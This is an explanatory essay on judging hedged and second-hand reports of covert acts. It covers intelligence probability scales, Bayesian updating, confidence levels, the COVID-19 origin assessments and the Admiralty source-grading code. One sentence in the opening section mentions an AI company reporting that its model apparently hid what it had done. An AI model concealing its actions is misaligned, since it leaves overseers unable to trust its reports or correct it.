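# How to weigh hedged, unverified and second-hand reports of covert actions and misbehaviour

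## What hedged reports are and how belief is measured

A hedged report is a claim whose author indicates some uncertainty about it. For example, an intelligence agency writes that a foreign government "probably" ordered a killing, a newspaper credits a story to "people familiar with the matter", or an AI company writes that one of its models "appeared" to hide what it had done. A reader can measure belief in such a claim as a probability, starting with some probability that the claim is true and adjusting it by an amount that depends on how the report came about. Treating the claim as settled, or setting it aside until proof turns up, would waste information.

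### Why covert acts leave poor evidence

Reports of covert acts tend to be hedged because someone has worked to spoil the evidence. The CIA analyst Sherman Kent observed in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that the things one most wants to know about another country are often the secrets it guards most closely, so knowledge of them is imperfect to the extent that it guards them successfully. Thin evidence alone therefore cannot settle whether an act took place, since there would be little evidence both if the act was well hidden and if it never happened.

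People who learn something often cannot show how they learned it. In January 2017, US intelligence agencies published their assessment that President Putin had ordered a campaign to influence the 2016 presidential election. According to the accompanying *Background to "Assessing Russian Activities and Intentions in Recent US Elections"* (2017), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates those agencies, the public version kept the conclusions of the classified one but left out the full supporting information because releasing it would expose sources and methods. The public could read the judgements and the hedges but had to take much of the evidence on trust.

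A prosecution does not always make the proof public. Intelligence that becomes relevant to a criminal case may fall under disclosure rules, and a court may then have to decide what the state can withhold. In *Striking the Balance* (King's Centre for the Study of Intelligence, November 2026), Dominic Murphy writes that this can leave a government with good reason to believe it knows who was responsible, but unable to prove it publicly or even reveal how strong its assessment is. His British examples include a 2024 fire at a London warehouse that held supplies for Ukraine, and suspected drone flights over the air base at Lakenheath in November 2026. Each may, but need not, point towards a hostile state.

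### Kinds of report

In an invented case, a cargo ship drags its anchor across the seabed and cuts a data cable, and people suspect a neighbouring government. A deckhand saw the captain read a message and then order the anchor down in calm weather. The deckhand's account is a first-hand report. He tells his sister, and she tells an embassy official, who sends home a second-hand report, meaning a claim from someone who did not observe the event.

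A week later a newspaper runs the story and credits "a person familiar with the matter". That makes the report anonymous, which is different from being second-hand. The unnamed person may be the deckhand, the official, or someone who talked to the official. Readers don't know which, though the newspaper's editors may.

The official's message is also a raw report, because it records what somebody said and nobody has yet vouched for it. Analysts at home compare it with the ship's track, the weather log and the ownership papers, and write that the neighbouring government probably ordered the cutting. That sentence is an assessment, meaning a judgement drawn from evidence and assumptions. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), usually cited as Intelligence Community Directive 203 or ICD 203, directs US analysts to distinguish clearly between underlying information and their assumptions and judgements,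 and to state an assumption openly when the argument depends on it. Here they may be assuming that no captain would drop anchor in that spot without orders. If incompetent captains anchor there every winter, the judgement loses much of its support, even though every fact in the file is still true.

In US intelligence writing, "we assess" and "we judge" mark a judgement, as ODNI explained in 2017. Some of these judgements rest on earlier judgements instead of directly on collected information, so a reader who sees "we assess" should ask what the judgement is based on.

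In court, the deckhand would give his account under oath and answer questions from the captain's lawyer, and a judge might well refuse to hear the sister's version. A British criminal court convicts only if the evidence leaves no reasonable doubt. This is one of several standards of proof, meaning the strength of evidence a body requires before it states a finding. The court also answers a narrower question, whether this captain committed this offence, so it could acquit him even if the analysts were right about the government.

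### Words for probabilities

Analysts' effort to fix the meaning of words like "probably" goes back to a misunderstanding over a US intelligence estimate of March 1951, which called an attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". A few days later the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Sherman Kent what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which jolted the chairman, who had taken it to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked his colleagues on the board that had worked on the text what odds they had in mind. Although they had all agreed to the phrase, their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%.

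The 1964 essay set out Kent's remedy, a short table that assigned percentages to terms. "Almost certain" meant 93%, give or take about six points, "probable" meant 75%, give or take about twelve, and so on down to "almost certainly not" at 7%. Kent reserved a bare "possible" for matters that are neither certain nor impossible and to which nobody can assign odds. Some colleagues, whom Kent called the "poets", thought the scheme gave language a bogus precision. They also argued that many readers would miss the intended meaning however carefully the writer chose the word. Kent admitted there was truth in this and deplored it. Kent considered "reportedly" the worst of the evasive words on his list. By itself it carries no weight, because the analysts handled scores of reports a day, ranging from almost certain truth to almost certain nonsense.

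Kent's scale caught on slowly. Wark's companion survey, *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, found general agreement about "probable" and some equivalents but much disagreement about other terms. Marchio (2014) recounts in *If the Weatherman Can* that the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, later printed Kent's values inside the cover of its estimates and in January 1976 tried plain percentages. Most readers who answered its survey liked the percentages, but only 128 of 750 answered. Words remained the norm, and ODNI now requires analysts who express a likelihood to use one of two sets of terms. The table shows both sets, with the nearest British term beside them.

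| US terms (ICD 203) | US range | Nearest UK term | UK range |
|---|---|---|---|
| almost no chance; remote | 1–5% | remote chance | above 0 to about 5% |
| very unlikely; highly improbable | 5–20% | highly unlikely | about 10–20% |
| unlikely; improbable | 20–45% | unlikely | about 25–35% |
| roughly even chance; roughly even odds | 45–55% | realistic possibility | about 40% to under 50% |
| likely; probable | 55–80% | likely or probable | about 55–75% |
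| very likely; highly probable | 80–95% | highly likely | about 80–90% |
| almost certain; nearly certain | 95–99% | almost certain | about 95% to under 100% |

The British figures come from the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), which calls the scale the Probability Yardstick. The government says Britain's Defence Intelligence developed the first version in the early 2000s. Officially, the scale uses words because most intelligence judgements do not rest on quantitative data, and a figure such as 55% would look more precise than it is.

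The British scale has gaps between its bands, unlike the US one, so a British analyst who settles on 38% has no term for it. The bigger difference is just below the middle, where an American analyst who puts a claim at 42% has to write "unlikely" and a British one writes "realistic possibility". Few readers would guess that the two terms can mean the same thing. Kent had noticed this problem, writing in a footnote that a 30% chance of something important is highly significant, yet "improbable" makes it sound like something to forget about. "Likely" can mislead too, since a claim at the bottom of the US band has a 45% chance of being false.

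A writer who uses "likely" may not be following the table. A former US analyst who wrote and edited thousands of assessments recalls in The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick* that only a tiny percentage used the ICD 203 framework. That is one person's recollection, but it fits with how people write, and journalists and company press offices don't have to use any scale. Terms like "likely" also don't express a confidence level, which is a separate label (low, moderate or high) for how sound the basis of a judgement is.

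### Prior, odds and likelihood ratio

A likelihood term gives the reader somebody else's probability. To work out their own, readers need three more ideas.

The prior is the probability a reader gives to a claim before taking the report into account. Odds express the same belief as the ratio of the chance that the claim is true to the chance that it is false, so a probability of 20% equals odds of 1 to 4. A report's likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the report is if the claim is true than if the claim is false. A report with a ratio of 1 is equally probable either way, so it should not change the reader's belief.

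Bayes' theorem, which takes its name from the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes, connects the three:

**posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio**

"Posterior" means after the report. The probability is the first number in the odds divided by the sum of both. Arbital's *High-speed intro to Bayes's rule* uses the example of a disease with one sick patient for every four healthy ones, and a test that comes up positive three times as often in the sick. A positive result multiplies the odds of sickness by three, from 1:4 to 3:4, so the probability that the patient is sick is 3/7, or 43%.

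The CIA experimented with this rule in 1967, and Zlotnick's *A Theorem for Prediction* explained it to colleagues using poker chips. One box of red and blue chips is 60% red and another is 40% red, and a gambler does not know which one is on the table. The probability of drawing a red chip is 0.6 from the first box and 0.4 from the second, a ratio of 1.5, so one red chip moves even odds to 3 to 2 for the mostly red box. A blue chip moves the odds back by the same factor. After twenty draws with twelve reds, the odds on the mostly red box are better than 5 to 1. Weak pieces of evidence add up in this way only if each draw is independent of the others.

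In the cable example, suppose 1% of cable cuts by anchors are deliberate. A source in the port reports sabotage in 60% of the cases where it happened and 5% where it did not. The likelihood ratio is 60/5, or 12. The prior odds are 1 to 99, so the posterior odds are 12 to 99. The probability of sabotage after the report is therefore 12/111, or about 11%.

Counting cases can help people who find that figure too low. Out of 10,000 cut cables, 100 are sabotage, and the source reports 60 of them. The other 9,900 are accidents, and the source wrongly reports 495 of those as sabotage. That makes 555 reports of sabotage, of which 60 are true. The source is wrong about only 5% of accidents, but accidents are so common that most of its reports of sabotage are false. A report from it is still useful because it raises the probability of sabotage from 1% to nearly 11%.

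The prior matters as much as the source. If sabotage accounted for 20% of cut cables, the same report would raise the probability to 75%, and if it accounted for half, to 92%. Two people who agree completely about how good the source is can still reach very different probabilities, and they should then debate how common sabotage is.

The ratio also depends on what the alternative to the hypothesis is, which is easy to get wrong. Zlotnick's *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis* gives the example of troops moving towards a border. If the alternative to war is ordinary peace, the movement may be twice as probable under war, which gives a ratio of 2. But if months of threats have already ruled out ordinary peace, the only live alternative is a bluff. Troops are about as likely to move in a bluff as before a war, so the ratio falls to about 1 and the analyst learns almost nothing from the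 report, however alarming it looks.

The way to weigh an unconfirmed report is to ask how likely it was to appear, rather than whether the event happened. Before 1962, agents and refugees made more than 200 reports of missiles in Cuba, and aerial photography confirmed none of them. Zlotnick saw that an analyst who first decided whether to believe such a report would be assuming the answer the analysis was supposed to produce. Discarding the reports was no better, since a hundred of them would then count for no more than one. Zlotnick instead asked how much more probable such unsubstantiated reports would be if the Soviet Union was about to ship strategic missiles than if it was not. Zlotnick admitted that this solution was inelegant, but it is still the right question for a hedged report, because a reader can try to answer it without knowing whether the report is true.

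An obvious objection to these numbers is that people make them up. Critics inside the CIA said that analysts would never agree on an exact ratio, and Zlotnick passed on the reply that they disagree just as much in prose, where nobody can see it. That reply doesn't show that anyone's number is accurate, and Zlotnick accepted that the arithmetic cannot correct a mistaken judgement about a single item. But it can reveal when people's overall impression is inconsistent with their judgements of the individual items. In University of Michigan experiments that Zlotnick describes, people judged pieces of evidence one at a time, and when their own ratios implied odds of 19 to 1 in favour of war, their overall impression was typically 2 to 1.

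The CIA's replay of the Cuban case started from odds of 10 to 1 against strategic missiles in January 1962. The evidence brought the odds to 3 to 1 against by mid-September and to even by the end of the first week of October, shortly before photographs showed the missiles. The analysts did the replay in 1967, when they already knew the outcome, so the result is weak support for the method. Zlotnick worried instead that the evidence covered so few separate subjects that the starting odds, which were partly guesswork, dominated the answer. Zlotnick thought that perhaps the best an analyst could do in that position was to say how far the evidence had shifted the odds, which in the Cuban replay was by a factor of ten.

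## What "low confidence" means in an intelligence assessment

Suppose two analysts each put the chance that someone cut the cable on purpose at 60%. One has interviewed the ship's crew and checked the weather log, while the other has read little besides the embassy official's message. Both would write "likely", but a reader would want to know which analyst wrote it, because the second could easily move to 30% or 85% by the end of the month.

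US intelligence agencies use a confidence level to describe the basis for a probability, not the probability itself. "Low confidence" therefore does not mean "probably false". Agencies also attach it to claims they consider more likely true than false.

### The official definitions

The National Intelligence Council (NIC), which produces joint assessments for the US intelligence agencies, explains its terms in a text box in its reports. In the version published with the January 2017 assessment of Russian interference, high confidence generally means that a judgement rests on high-quality information from several sources, though it may still be wrong. Moderate confidence means that the information is plausible and credibly sourced, but not good enough or well enough corroborated for a higher level. Low confidence means that the information's credibility or plausibility is uncertain, that it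 is too fragmented or poorly corroborated for solid inferences, or that the sources may be unreliable.

That last definition can apply to a doubtful source with a complete story or to a trustworthy source who saw only a small part of the event. The first case calls for checking the source, and the second for finding more witnesses.

Under ODNI's directive ICD 203, analysts may base their confidence on the logic and evidence behind a judgement, including the amount and quality of their source material, and on their understanding of the topic. To avoid confusion, they must not put a confidence level and a likelihood term in the same sentence. For the cable, they could correctly write, "The neighbouring government probably ordered the cutting. We have low confidence in this judgement because our only witness reached us through two other people." The clause after "because" is the most useful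 part. ICD 203 requires analysts to explain the causes of their uncertainty, but often only the confidence label reaches the public.

### How the label developed

In a 2019 paper released by ODNI (2024), researchers at the National Intelligence University, a US government institution, traced the history of confidence levels. Kent's essay on probability words did not cover confidence. In the 1950s analysts used the term mainly for numbers, much as statisticians use a margin of error. For example, a 1953 paper on Soviet production statistics suggested restating each estimate to show how much confidence it deserved.

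In its 1976 experiment with percentages, the Defense Intelligence Agency had analysts put a letter from A to C next to each percentage to show their confidence in the source material. Marchio found that readers had little enthusiasm for the letters. That July the agency dropped them and extended the percentages to all major judgements in one of its main product lines. In 1984 a committee of weapons specialists mixed confidence and likelihood again when it issued a "Confidence Level Table" that matched likelihood expressions with ranges of probability.

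Confidence levels became more common shortly before the October 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons, which included a box that sorted selected judgements into high, moderate and low confidence. According to *J. Explaining Uncertainties*, part of the Senate's review of the estimate, every judgement about biological weapons in the box was under "high", including the judgement that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons. The search for such weapons after the invasion was fruitless, making the estimate the worst failure associated with confidence levels.

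Nobody had defined the confidence levels in the estimate. Friedman and Zeckhauser point out in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making* (2018) that "high confidence" might have meant that the claim was about 90% likely to be true, or that it was about 60% likely and most analysts agreed it was likely. They quote Michael Morell, a former deputy director of the CIA, who thought the analysts' biggest mistake was never rigorously asking themselves how confident they were. If Morell is right, the label in the box was not based on a rigorous assessment of their confidence.

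In 2004 Congress required reviewers to check whether intelligence products properly express uncertainty or confidence. ODNI's first version of ICD 203, in 2007, told analysts to give a confidence level and the reason for it, but it did not define the levels. According to the university's paper, most agencies settled on the same three levels but disagreed about the criteria. All of them gave most weight to the quality of the sources. Some also considered the number and kind of assumptions, the difficulty of the question, or the potential for deception, so one agency may assign "low" confidence to a judgment that another would rate "moderate".

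In 2013 a senior official, Robert Cardillo, issued guidance to sort this out after complaints from senior readers. He described confidence as the degree of conviction in a judgement, which mainly reflects trust in the sources, and told analysts in the NIC and on the President's daily briefing to state it in a separate sentence from the probability. ODNI put that separation into the 2015 directive. But agencies were still issuing new guidance notes in December 2018, which the university's researchers took as a strong sign that the confusion persisted. The directive's later technical amendments concern staff training and the office that handles complaints about analysis, and do not define the three levels either.

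The researchers also noticed "what appears to be a default to 'moderate'" in most products. They gave no count, so this is an impression, though they knew the material well. If they are right, a reader learns little from "moderate", since an analyst may have written it out of habit. "Low" and "high" are more informative because the analyst chose them over the default.

### Three kinds of confidence

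The university's researchers used two invented countries to show that probability and confidence are related. They thought an analyst could plausibly write, with moderate confidence, that Sylvania will probably invade Freedonia tomorrow, but that it would be nonsensical to write with *low* confidence that Sylvania will *almost certainly* do so.

Whether it is nonsense depends on what "confidence" means. Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that the label combines three attributes that can vary separately.

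*Reliability of available evidence* is the degree to which a judgement depends on evidence about the particular case rather than the analyst's prior. One doctor may tell a patient that a disease is very unlikely because it is rare, and another may say the same after many tests. Both may give the same probability, but only the second can defend it without relying on the disease's rarity.

*Range of reasonable opinion* is how far sensible people could differ about the probability. Climate scientists can base forecasts on detailed simulations and still get substantially different results because they use different models. In the Iraq estimate, State Department analysts disputed that Iraq's purchases of aluminium tubes showed it intended to build uranium centrifuges. Readers need to know about such a dissent even when the majority is firm in its view.

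*Responsiveness to new information* is how much analysts expect their view to change if they keep working with the time and resources they have. Suppose an analyst puts the probability of sabotage at 60% and is about to receive the ship's radio log. She thinks the log is equally likely to move her to 95% or to 25%. These average 60%, her current estimate. If she expected the log to raise her estimate on average, she should already have raised it. A colleague also says 60% but expects the log to move him only to 62% or 58%. Anyone deciding what to do about the cable has good reason to wait for the log if she is right about it, but almost none if he is.

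These attributes can imply different levels of confidence. Friedman and Zeckhauser give the example of estimating the chance of war between the United States and China by 2030. Any estimate is speculative and reasonable people disagree widely, which suggests low confidence. But another month of study is unlikely to change anyone's estimate, so confidence in the third sense is high.

If confidence refers to the range of opinion, the university's researchers are nearly right about the Sylvania sentence. An analyst's overall probability is an average of the figures she thinks could be correct, weighted by how plausible she finds each one. To reach 97%, she can give no more than 6% of the weight to figures of 50% or lower, even if she puts all the rest on 100%. The same arithmetic limits the chance that further work will bring her down to 50% or below. An analyst who is almost certain therefore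 has little room for either kind of doubt, and much less than one at 60%.

An analyst can be almost certain of a judgement and still report low confidence in it because the evidence is weak. Suppose that only 1% of cable cuts by anchors are deliberate, and that an analyst has just heard of a new one. She should write that it was almost certainly an accident, but report low confidence because she knows nothing about this particular ship. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, recalls that he was almost certain a Syrian reactor was part of a weapons programme but gave the president that judgement with low confidence.

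I think the Sylvania example sounds absurd mainly because an invasion on any given day is improbable.

An analyst needs strong evidence about the case to move from a very low prior to near certainty, and an analyst who has such evidence should not report low confidence. But an analyst with no sources in Sylvania could sensibly report, with low confidence, that "Sylvania almost certainly will not invade tomorrow", because the prior probability of an invasion tomorrow is already very low.

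Covert wrongdoing, like the invasion, is usually unlikely before the evidence is considered, because most people and governments are not committing the act in question at a given moment. If an agency were almost certain that a particular official ordered a killing, but had low confidence in that judgement, a reader should look for the assumption behind the near certainty. The agency might also be overconfident. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of about 2,000 national security officials, found that they share biases common among the general public, though two minutes of training significantly improved their performance.

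Following classical decision theory, most decision theorists think the reliability of an estimate shouldn't change how we treat it, so a 60% chance should count the same whether it comes from a month of interviews or from a guess. Friedman and Zeckhauser accept this but argue that reliability matters ethically, since many people think it wrong for a government to harm someone without concrete evidence about that person. Reliability also matters to a reader who is forming a belief. If an agency's judgement depends heavily on its prior, a reader with a different prior has less reason to adopt the agency's figure.

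### Whether people can tell probability from confidence

Some observers have doubted that confidence levels add anything to likelihood terms. Arms Control Wonk (2008), a blog about nuclear weapons policy, raised this doubt about the NIC's 2007 estimate on Iran. In that estimate, analysts assessed "with high confidence" that Iranian military entities had been working to develop nuclear weapons until autumn 2003, but gave no likelihood term. Saylor Academy's *Looking at the Fine Print* criticises this omission because it leaves readers to guess whether high confidence means 70% or 99%.

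Friedman and Zeckhauser ran two experiments to find out whether people can use the distinctions. In August 2016 they surveyed 223 national security professionals at the National War College, where mid-career officers and officials study, with a response rate of 88%. Each participant read about a proposed hostage rescue, a proposed drone strike and a proposal to restrict air travel after a reported terrorist plot. In the hostage scenario, analysts put the chance that the hostages were in a compound at either 60% or 75%. The researchers randomly varied this estimate and three other details in the text: whether the analysts had little or much reliable evidence, whether they disagreed significantly, and whether further investigation could substantially change their view.

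Participants then rated, on a seven-point scale, how strongly they agreed that decision makers should approve the action, that decision makers should gather more information first, that acting on the available information was ethically problematic, and that the action would be hard to defend to the public. Probability, reliability of evidence, disagreement and the prospect of new information each affected at least two of these ratings. The effect of reliability on support for action fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06), while the effects of the other three were significant.

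When the analysts' view could still change substantially, participants favoured waiting for more information whether or not the analysts disagreed (ratings of 5.32 with disagreement and 5.19 without). When further work was unlikely to change the analysts' view, disagreement clearly increased participants' preference for waiting (5.01 against 4.31). Participants hesitated to act on a disputed judgement even when told that waiting would not help much. Whether that hesitation was sensible or a mistake depends on how much harm the delay would do.

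The second experiment used 1,000 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid tasks. Each answered 10 of 20 forecasting questions, such as whether Hillary Clinton would win the 2016 election. After giving a probability, they rated on five-point scales whether they could defend it with reliable information, whether reasonable people could give substantially different answers, and whether further study could substantially change their own answer. They gave all three kinds of confidence the same rating only 17% of the time, and their ratings differed by at least three points 25% of the time. Correlations between the three ratings ranged from 0.27 to 0.53.

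Random answers could also produce such differences, so the researchers checked whether particular questions shifted particular ratings in a consistent way. About 65% of these effects were statistically significant. On the Clinton question, for example, people thought their evidence was unusually good and that they were unusually unlikely to change their minds, but they also thought reasonable people were unusually likely to disagree. The experiment tested whether people could separate the three ideas, but not whether the forecasts they rated highly were more accurate.

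Participants in both experiments were given plain sentences explaining the three kinds of confidence, whereas readers of real assessments usually get one word. Irwin and Mandel (2022), in *Communicating uncertainty in national security intelligence*, studied how intelligence analysts and lay readers interpret the official terms, and found that both groups confused probability with confidence. A lower confidence level should mainly widen the range of probabilities that a reader considers reasonable, but the confidence terms affected where people placed the range more than how wide they made it. The two studies are compatible, because people can use the distinctions when someone explains them but don't infer them from the label.

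### The origin of COVID-19

The US assessments of how COVID-19 began are a good test because the agencies have published confidence levels on both sides of the question. They consider it plausible either that an infected animal passed the virus to a human naturally or that the outbreak began with a research-related incident, such as a laboratory worker becoming infected during an experiment or while collecting samples. The agencies agree that China did not develop the virus as a biological weapon.

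The positions for 2021 come from an official statement reproduced in Intelligence Community News' *ODNI issues new statement on COVID-19's origins* and from the U.S. Intelligence Community's *Updated Assessment on COVID-19 Origins*. Those for 2023 come from a declassified report by ODNI (2023), which gave no confidence levels. The latest are in an NIC memo of 17 January 2025, which ODNI (2026) released after a lawsuit by the group U.S. Right to Know. Hart's *The Lab-Leak Memos*, a newsletter article that favours the laboratory explanation, quotes from a less redacted version released in November 2026.

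| Date | Natural exposure | Research-related incident | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | two agencies (low or moderate confidence) | one agency (low or moderate) | most agencies |
| August 2021 | four agencies and the NIC (low) | one agency, the FBI (moderate) | three agencies |
| June 2023 | four agencies and the NIC | FBI and Energy Department | CIA and one other |
| January 2025 | four agencies and the NIC | FBI (moderate), Energy Department (low), CIA (low) | apparently one agency |

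In 2021 the analysts explained that most of them could not go above low confidence because they had little diagnostic information, meaning information that would help them distinguish between the two explanations. For example, several researchers at the Wuhan Institute of Virology reportedly fell ill in autumn 2019. By 2023 ODNI had concluded that these reports neither supported nor refuted either explanation, because several diseases could have caused the symptoms and some symptoms did not fit COVID-19. The reports' likelihood ratio was therefore about 1, even though they sound incriminating.

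The three kinds of confidence describe the agencies' position more fully than the label "low confidence" does. The evidence about the first infection was poor and the range of opinion was wide. The agencies' views were, in principle, highly responsive to new information, since proof that a Wuhan laboratory held the virus or a very close relative before the outbreak would have changed many minds. But they had little prospect of obtaining such information. They thought they would most likely need China's cooperation to settle the matter, and China was obstructing investigations. Hart quotes an October 2023 memo in which the NIC wrote "No specific action planned" beside the first two gaps on its list.

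It would be a mistake to count the agencies' judgements like votes, or to assume that the FBI's "moderate" counts for more than five "lows", because the agencies may have used different criteria for the levels and were drawing on much of the same evidence. According to ODNI, they disagreed largely because they weighed intelligence reporting, scientific publications and the gaps in each differently. The FBI and the Energy Department favoured a laboratory incident for different reasons, which would strengthen the case if both reasons were good, but less so if each agency found the other's reason unconvincing.

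In the summary of the U.S. Intelligence Community's 2021 assessment, most agencies "assess with low confidence that SARS-CoV-2 probably was not genetically engineered". This puts a confidence level and a likelihood term in one sentence, against the rule in ICD 203. The body of the assessment leaves "probably" out of that judgement, and a reader cannot tell whether the omission is meant to change the meaning.

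In January 2025 the CIA moved from undecided to favouring a research-related origin of COVID-19. A spokesperson's statement, quoted by CBS News, said the agency assessed with low confidence that such an origin "is more likely than a natural origin". It added that both remained plausible. If these are the only two explanations, "more likely" could mean any probability above 50%. The CIA did not publish a figure.

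Fortune (2025) reported that the change did not result from new intelligence. The work began under the Biden administration, and the new CIA director, John Ratcliffe, ordered its release two days after being sworn in. According to the NIC's memo, written before the change of administration, the shift followed a review of earlier reporting, new open-source information and consultations with experts. The timing of the release may have been political, but the new administration did not produce the judgement. A fresh look at mostly old evidence is a weaker reason to change one's mind about where the virus came from than new evidence would be.

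The CIA thinks a laboratory origin is the more likely of the two explanations for Covid, but has a weak basis for thinking so. The Daily Mail's headline, "CIA now says Covid DID come from Chinese lab", presented this comparison as a fact and left out the low confidence. Science Feedback, a fact-checking organisation, rated the headline misleading. Some readers may make the opposite mistake and take "low confidence" to mean that the CIA doubts the laboratory explanation.

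Redaction can also remove the hedge. According to Hart, the version of the memo released in June 2026 showed the sentence in which the CIA joined the FBI and the Energy Department, but the next sentence, "CIA has low confidence in this judgment", stayed blacked out until November. Anyone who read only the June version would have seen a stronger claim than the CIA had made.

Hart argues that every agency that has publicly changed its mind has moved towards the laboratory explanation. This is true of the agencies the government has named, but the number of bodies that favoured a natural origin rose from two to five between May and August 2021, so some unnamed agencies must have moved the other way.

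People often cite an assessment by Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, as further support. German newspapers reported in March 2025 that in 2020 the BND had put the probability that a laboratory accident was the cause at 80% or more. For the public, this is a second-hand report of a secret assessment. It includes a probability, which the CIA did not give, but a probability does not show how good the evidence behind it was. The BND may have had better evidence than the CIA, but nobody can tell by comparing "80%" with "low confidence".

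The January 2025 memo also recorded that two agencies had changed their confidence levels in some judgements "because of new reporting", according to U.S. Right to Know's *Newly released U.S. intelligence memo reveals plans for independent COVID origins study*. The agencies' names and the underlying intelligence remain redacted, so the public cannot treat the changes as evidence for either explanation. The NIC also mentioned plans for a panel of outside experts, though it is unclear whether the government ever set one up.

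In June 2026 the Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, released further records. A statement in ODNI's *Press Releases 2026* (2026) described research at the Wuhan institute as "now widely viewed as the source of the unintentional lab leak". *US intelligence chief releases declassified COVID-19 records, alleges Fauci misled Congress* (Çebi Demir, 2026) reported at the time that the agencies had still not reached a definitive conclusion. The phrase "widely viewed" leaves out who holds the view, how probable they think it is and what they base it on. In their most recent public positions, four agencies and the NIC still favoured a natural origin.

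## Rating the source and rating the information

Before analysts reach a judgement and assign it a confidence level, they have to decide how much weight each report deserves. The embassy official's message about the cable would often reach them already graded. The best-known grading system is the Admiralty Code, also called the NATO system, which Britain's Naval Intelligence Division developed during the Second World War. Whoever files a report gives it a letter for source reliability, based mainly on the source's record, and a number for information credibility, based mainly on how well the item fits with other information. Often an analyst who has never met the source then has to interpret the grade.

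### What each grade requires

NATO's 2003 standard, STANAG 2511, defines each grade in a sentence or two. The tables paraphrase the text as Dragos posted it. "Target" means the person or organisation a report is about.

| Letter | Label | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| A | completely reliable | a long-tested source that users can depend on |
| B | usually reliable | past successes, with some doubt in the particular case |
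| C | fairly reliable | occasional past use, enough for some confidence |
| D | not usually reliable | past use, with more failures than successes |
| E | unreliable | past use showing that the source deserves no confidence |
| F | reliability cannot be judged | no past use |

| Number | Label | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | confirmed by other sources | certainty that the item comes from a different source than the existing information |
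| 2 | probably true | enough earlier reports to make it likely, but no guarantee of independence |
| 3 | possibly true | too little confirmation for a 2, but no conflict with the target's known behaviour |
| 4 | doubtful | some conflict with the target's known behaviour |
| 5 | improbable | contradiction of earlier information, or marked conflict with known behaviour |
| 6 | truth cannot be judged | no known behaviour to compare it with |

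Graders must consider the letter and the number independently, so any combination is allowed. NATO also asks them to grade each item in a report separately where possible. If a harbour pilot reports that a ship dropped its anchor and that the captain had orders to do so, the two claims may deserve different numbers.

F and 6 mean that the grader has nothing to go on, although their place at the end of the scale makes them look like the worst grades. An F source has no track record, unlike an E source, which has a bad one. The US Army's version of the scale, reproduced in *Intelligence source and information reliability*, describes an F source as one that "may or may not be reliable". Graders give a 5 when something counts against the claim and a 6 when they know of nothing to compare it with. A reader who gets an F report still has to choose a likelihood ratio, and can start from how often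 new sources of the same kind have turned out to be right.

The definition of C covers sources that have only occasionally been used, so a source with two reports, both correct, may get the same letter as one with a long but mediocre record. The numbers also switch tests partway down the scale. A 1 or a 2 depends on other reports of the same thing, whereas a 3 or a 4 depends on whether the target usually behaves that way.

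The behaviour test can underrate reports of covert acts, because a government that does something for the first time is departing from its past behaviour. In September 1962, US analysts thought that putting strategic missiles in Cuba would break with Soviet practice. Under these definitions, an unconfirmed report of such missiles would probably have been rated no better than 4.

A reader can also count the same doubt twice. In the earlier example, 1% of anchor cuts were sabotage, and a report with a likelihood ratio of 12 raised the probability to about 11%. Suppose the grader rates that report 4 ("doubtful") because sabotage is so rare. A reader who then cuts the ratio from 12 to 3 gets odds of 3 to 99, or about 3%. But the 1% prior already accounts for that rarity. To avoid this mistake, the reader needs to know why the grader chose a 4.

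### Grading three reports

The harbour pilot has reported to the embassy for years and is usually right, though he once confused two ships with similar names. He says the ship slowed and dropped anchor directly above the cable. The coastguard's radar shows the same thing, and the radar operators have never spoken to him. His record earns a B and the independent confirmation earns a 1, so the report's grade is B1.

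An official in the neighbouring country's defence ministry, who has never been wrong in ten years, reports that a navy submarine cut the cable with a tool. Her report contradicts the radar track and the damage to the cable, which looks like the work of an anchor, so it gets an A5. A compromise rating of C3 would be wrong because it would hide the fact that an excellent source disagrees with the rest of the file, which is what an analyst most needs to know.

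The third report is an unsigned email from somebody who claims to work for the shipping company. The writer says an officer of the neighbour's security service told the captain where to anchor. Nobody at the embassy has dealt with the writer before, so the source's rating is F. The neighbour has used merchant ships for such jobs before and nothing contradicts the claim, but nothing confirms it, so the information's rating is 3.

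Distrust of anonymous emails does not justify an E4, because an E requires a bad record and a 4 requires a conflict with known behaviour, and there is no evidence of either. If the embassy knew nothing about how the neighbour uses merchant ships, the right grade would be F6. If phone records later showed the officer calling the captain just before the anchor dropped, the number could improve to 1, but the letter would stay at F because one accurate report is not enough to establish a record.

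### How graders use the code

Graders rarely use most of the 36 combinations. Baker, McKendry and Mace (1968) studied the grades on short battlefield reports in a US Army field exercise. According to Samet's (1975) summary in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, fewer than half of the reports had grades. Of the graded reports, 87% had a letter and number of the same rank (A1, B2, C3 and so on), and 74% were B2.

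Some clustering along the diagonal is reasonable and does not prove that graders were careless. Good sources should be right more often than bad ones, and as Samet points out, a grader who knows only the source's record has no better guide to whether a report is true.

The frequent use of B2 is harder to defend, because readers can't learn much from a grade given to 74% of the graded reports in the exercise. Suppose half of those reports were true. Even if every true report got a B2, almost half of the false ones must have got one too. A B2 would then have at most roughly doubled the odds that a report was true.

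In *Improving Information Evaluation for Intelligence Production* (2019), Irwin and Mandel say they think graders choose B2 because it is the safest rating. It lets them present a report as valuable without seeming overconfident or uncritical. If so, B2 has the same problem as the habitual use of "moderate" for confidence levels.

Training may not be enough to fix this. In a later study by Baker and Mace, officers on an intelligence course graded reports for which the school had a model answer. Their number differed from the model answer about half the time, and their letter differed less often. A flow chart of simple questions, designed to lead them to the right grade, did not improve their ratings.

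### How readers interpret the grades

Samet studied what the grades meant to the people who receive them. The participants were 37 US Army captains near the end of an intelligence course, and 21 of them had used the code before. They completed six tasks on paper and repeated four of them two weeks later. Samet had dropped 12 other officers for giving incoherent answers, so the results may make the code look better than it is.

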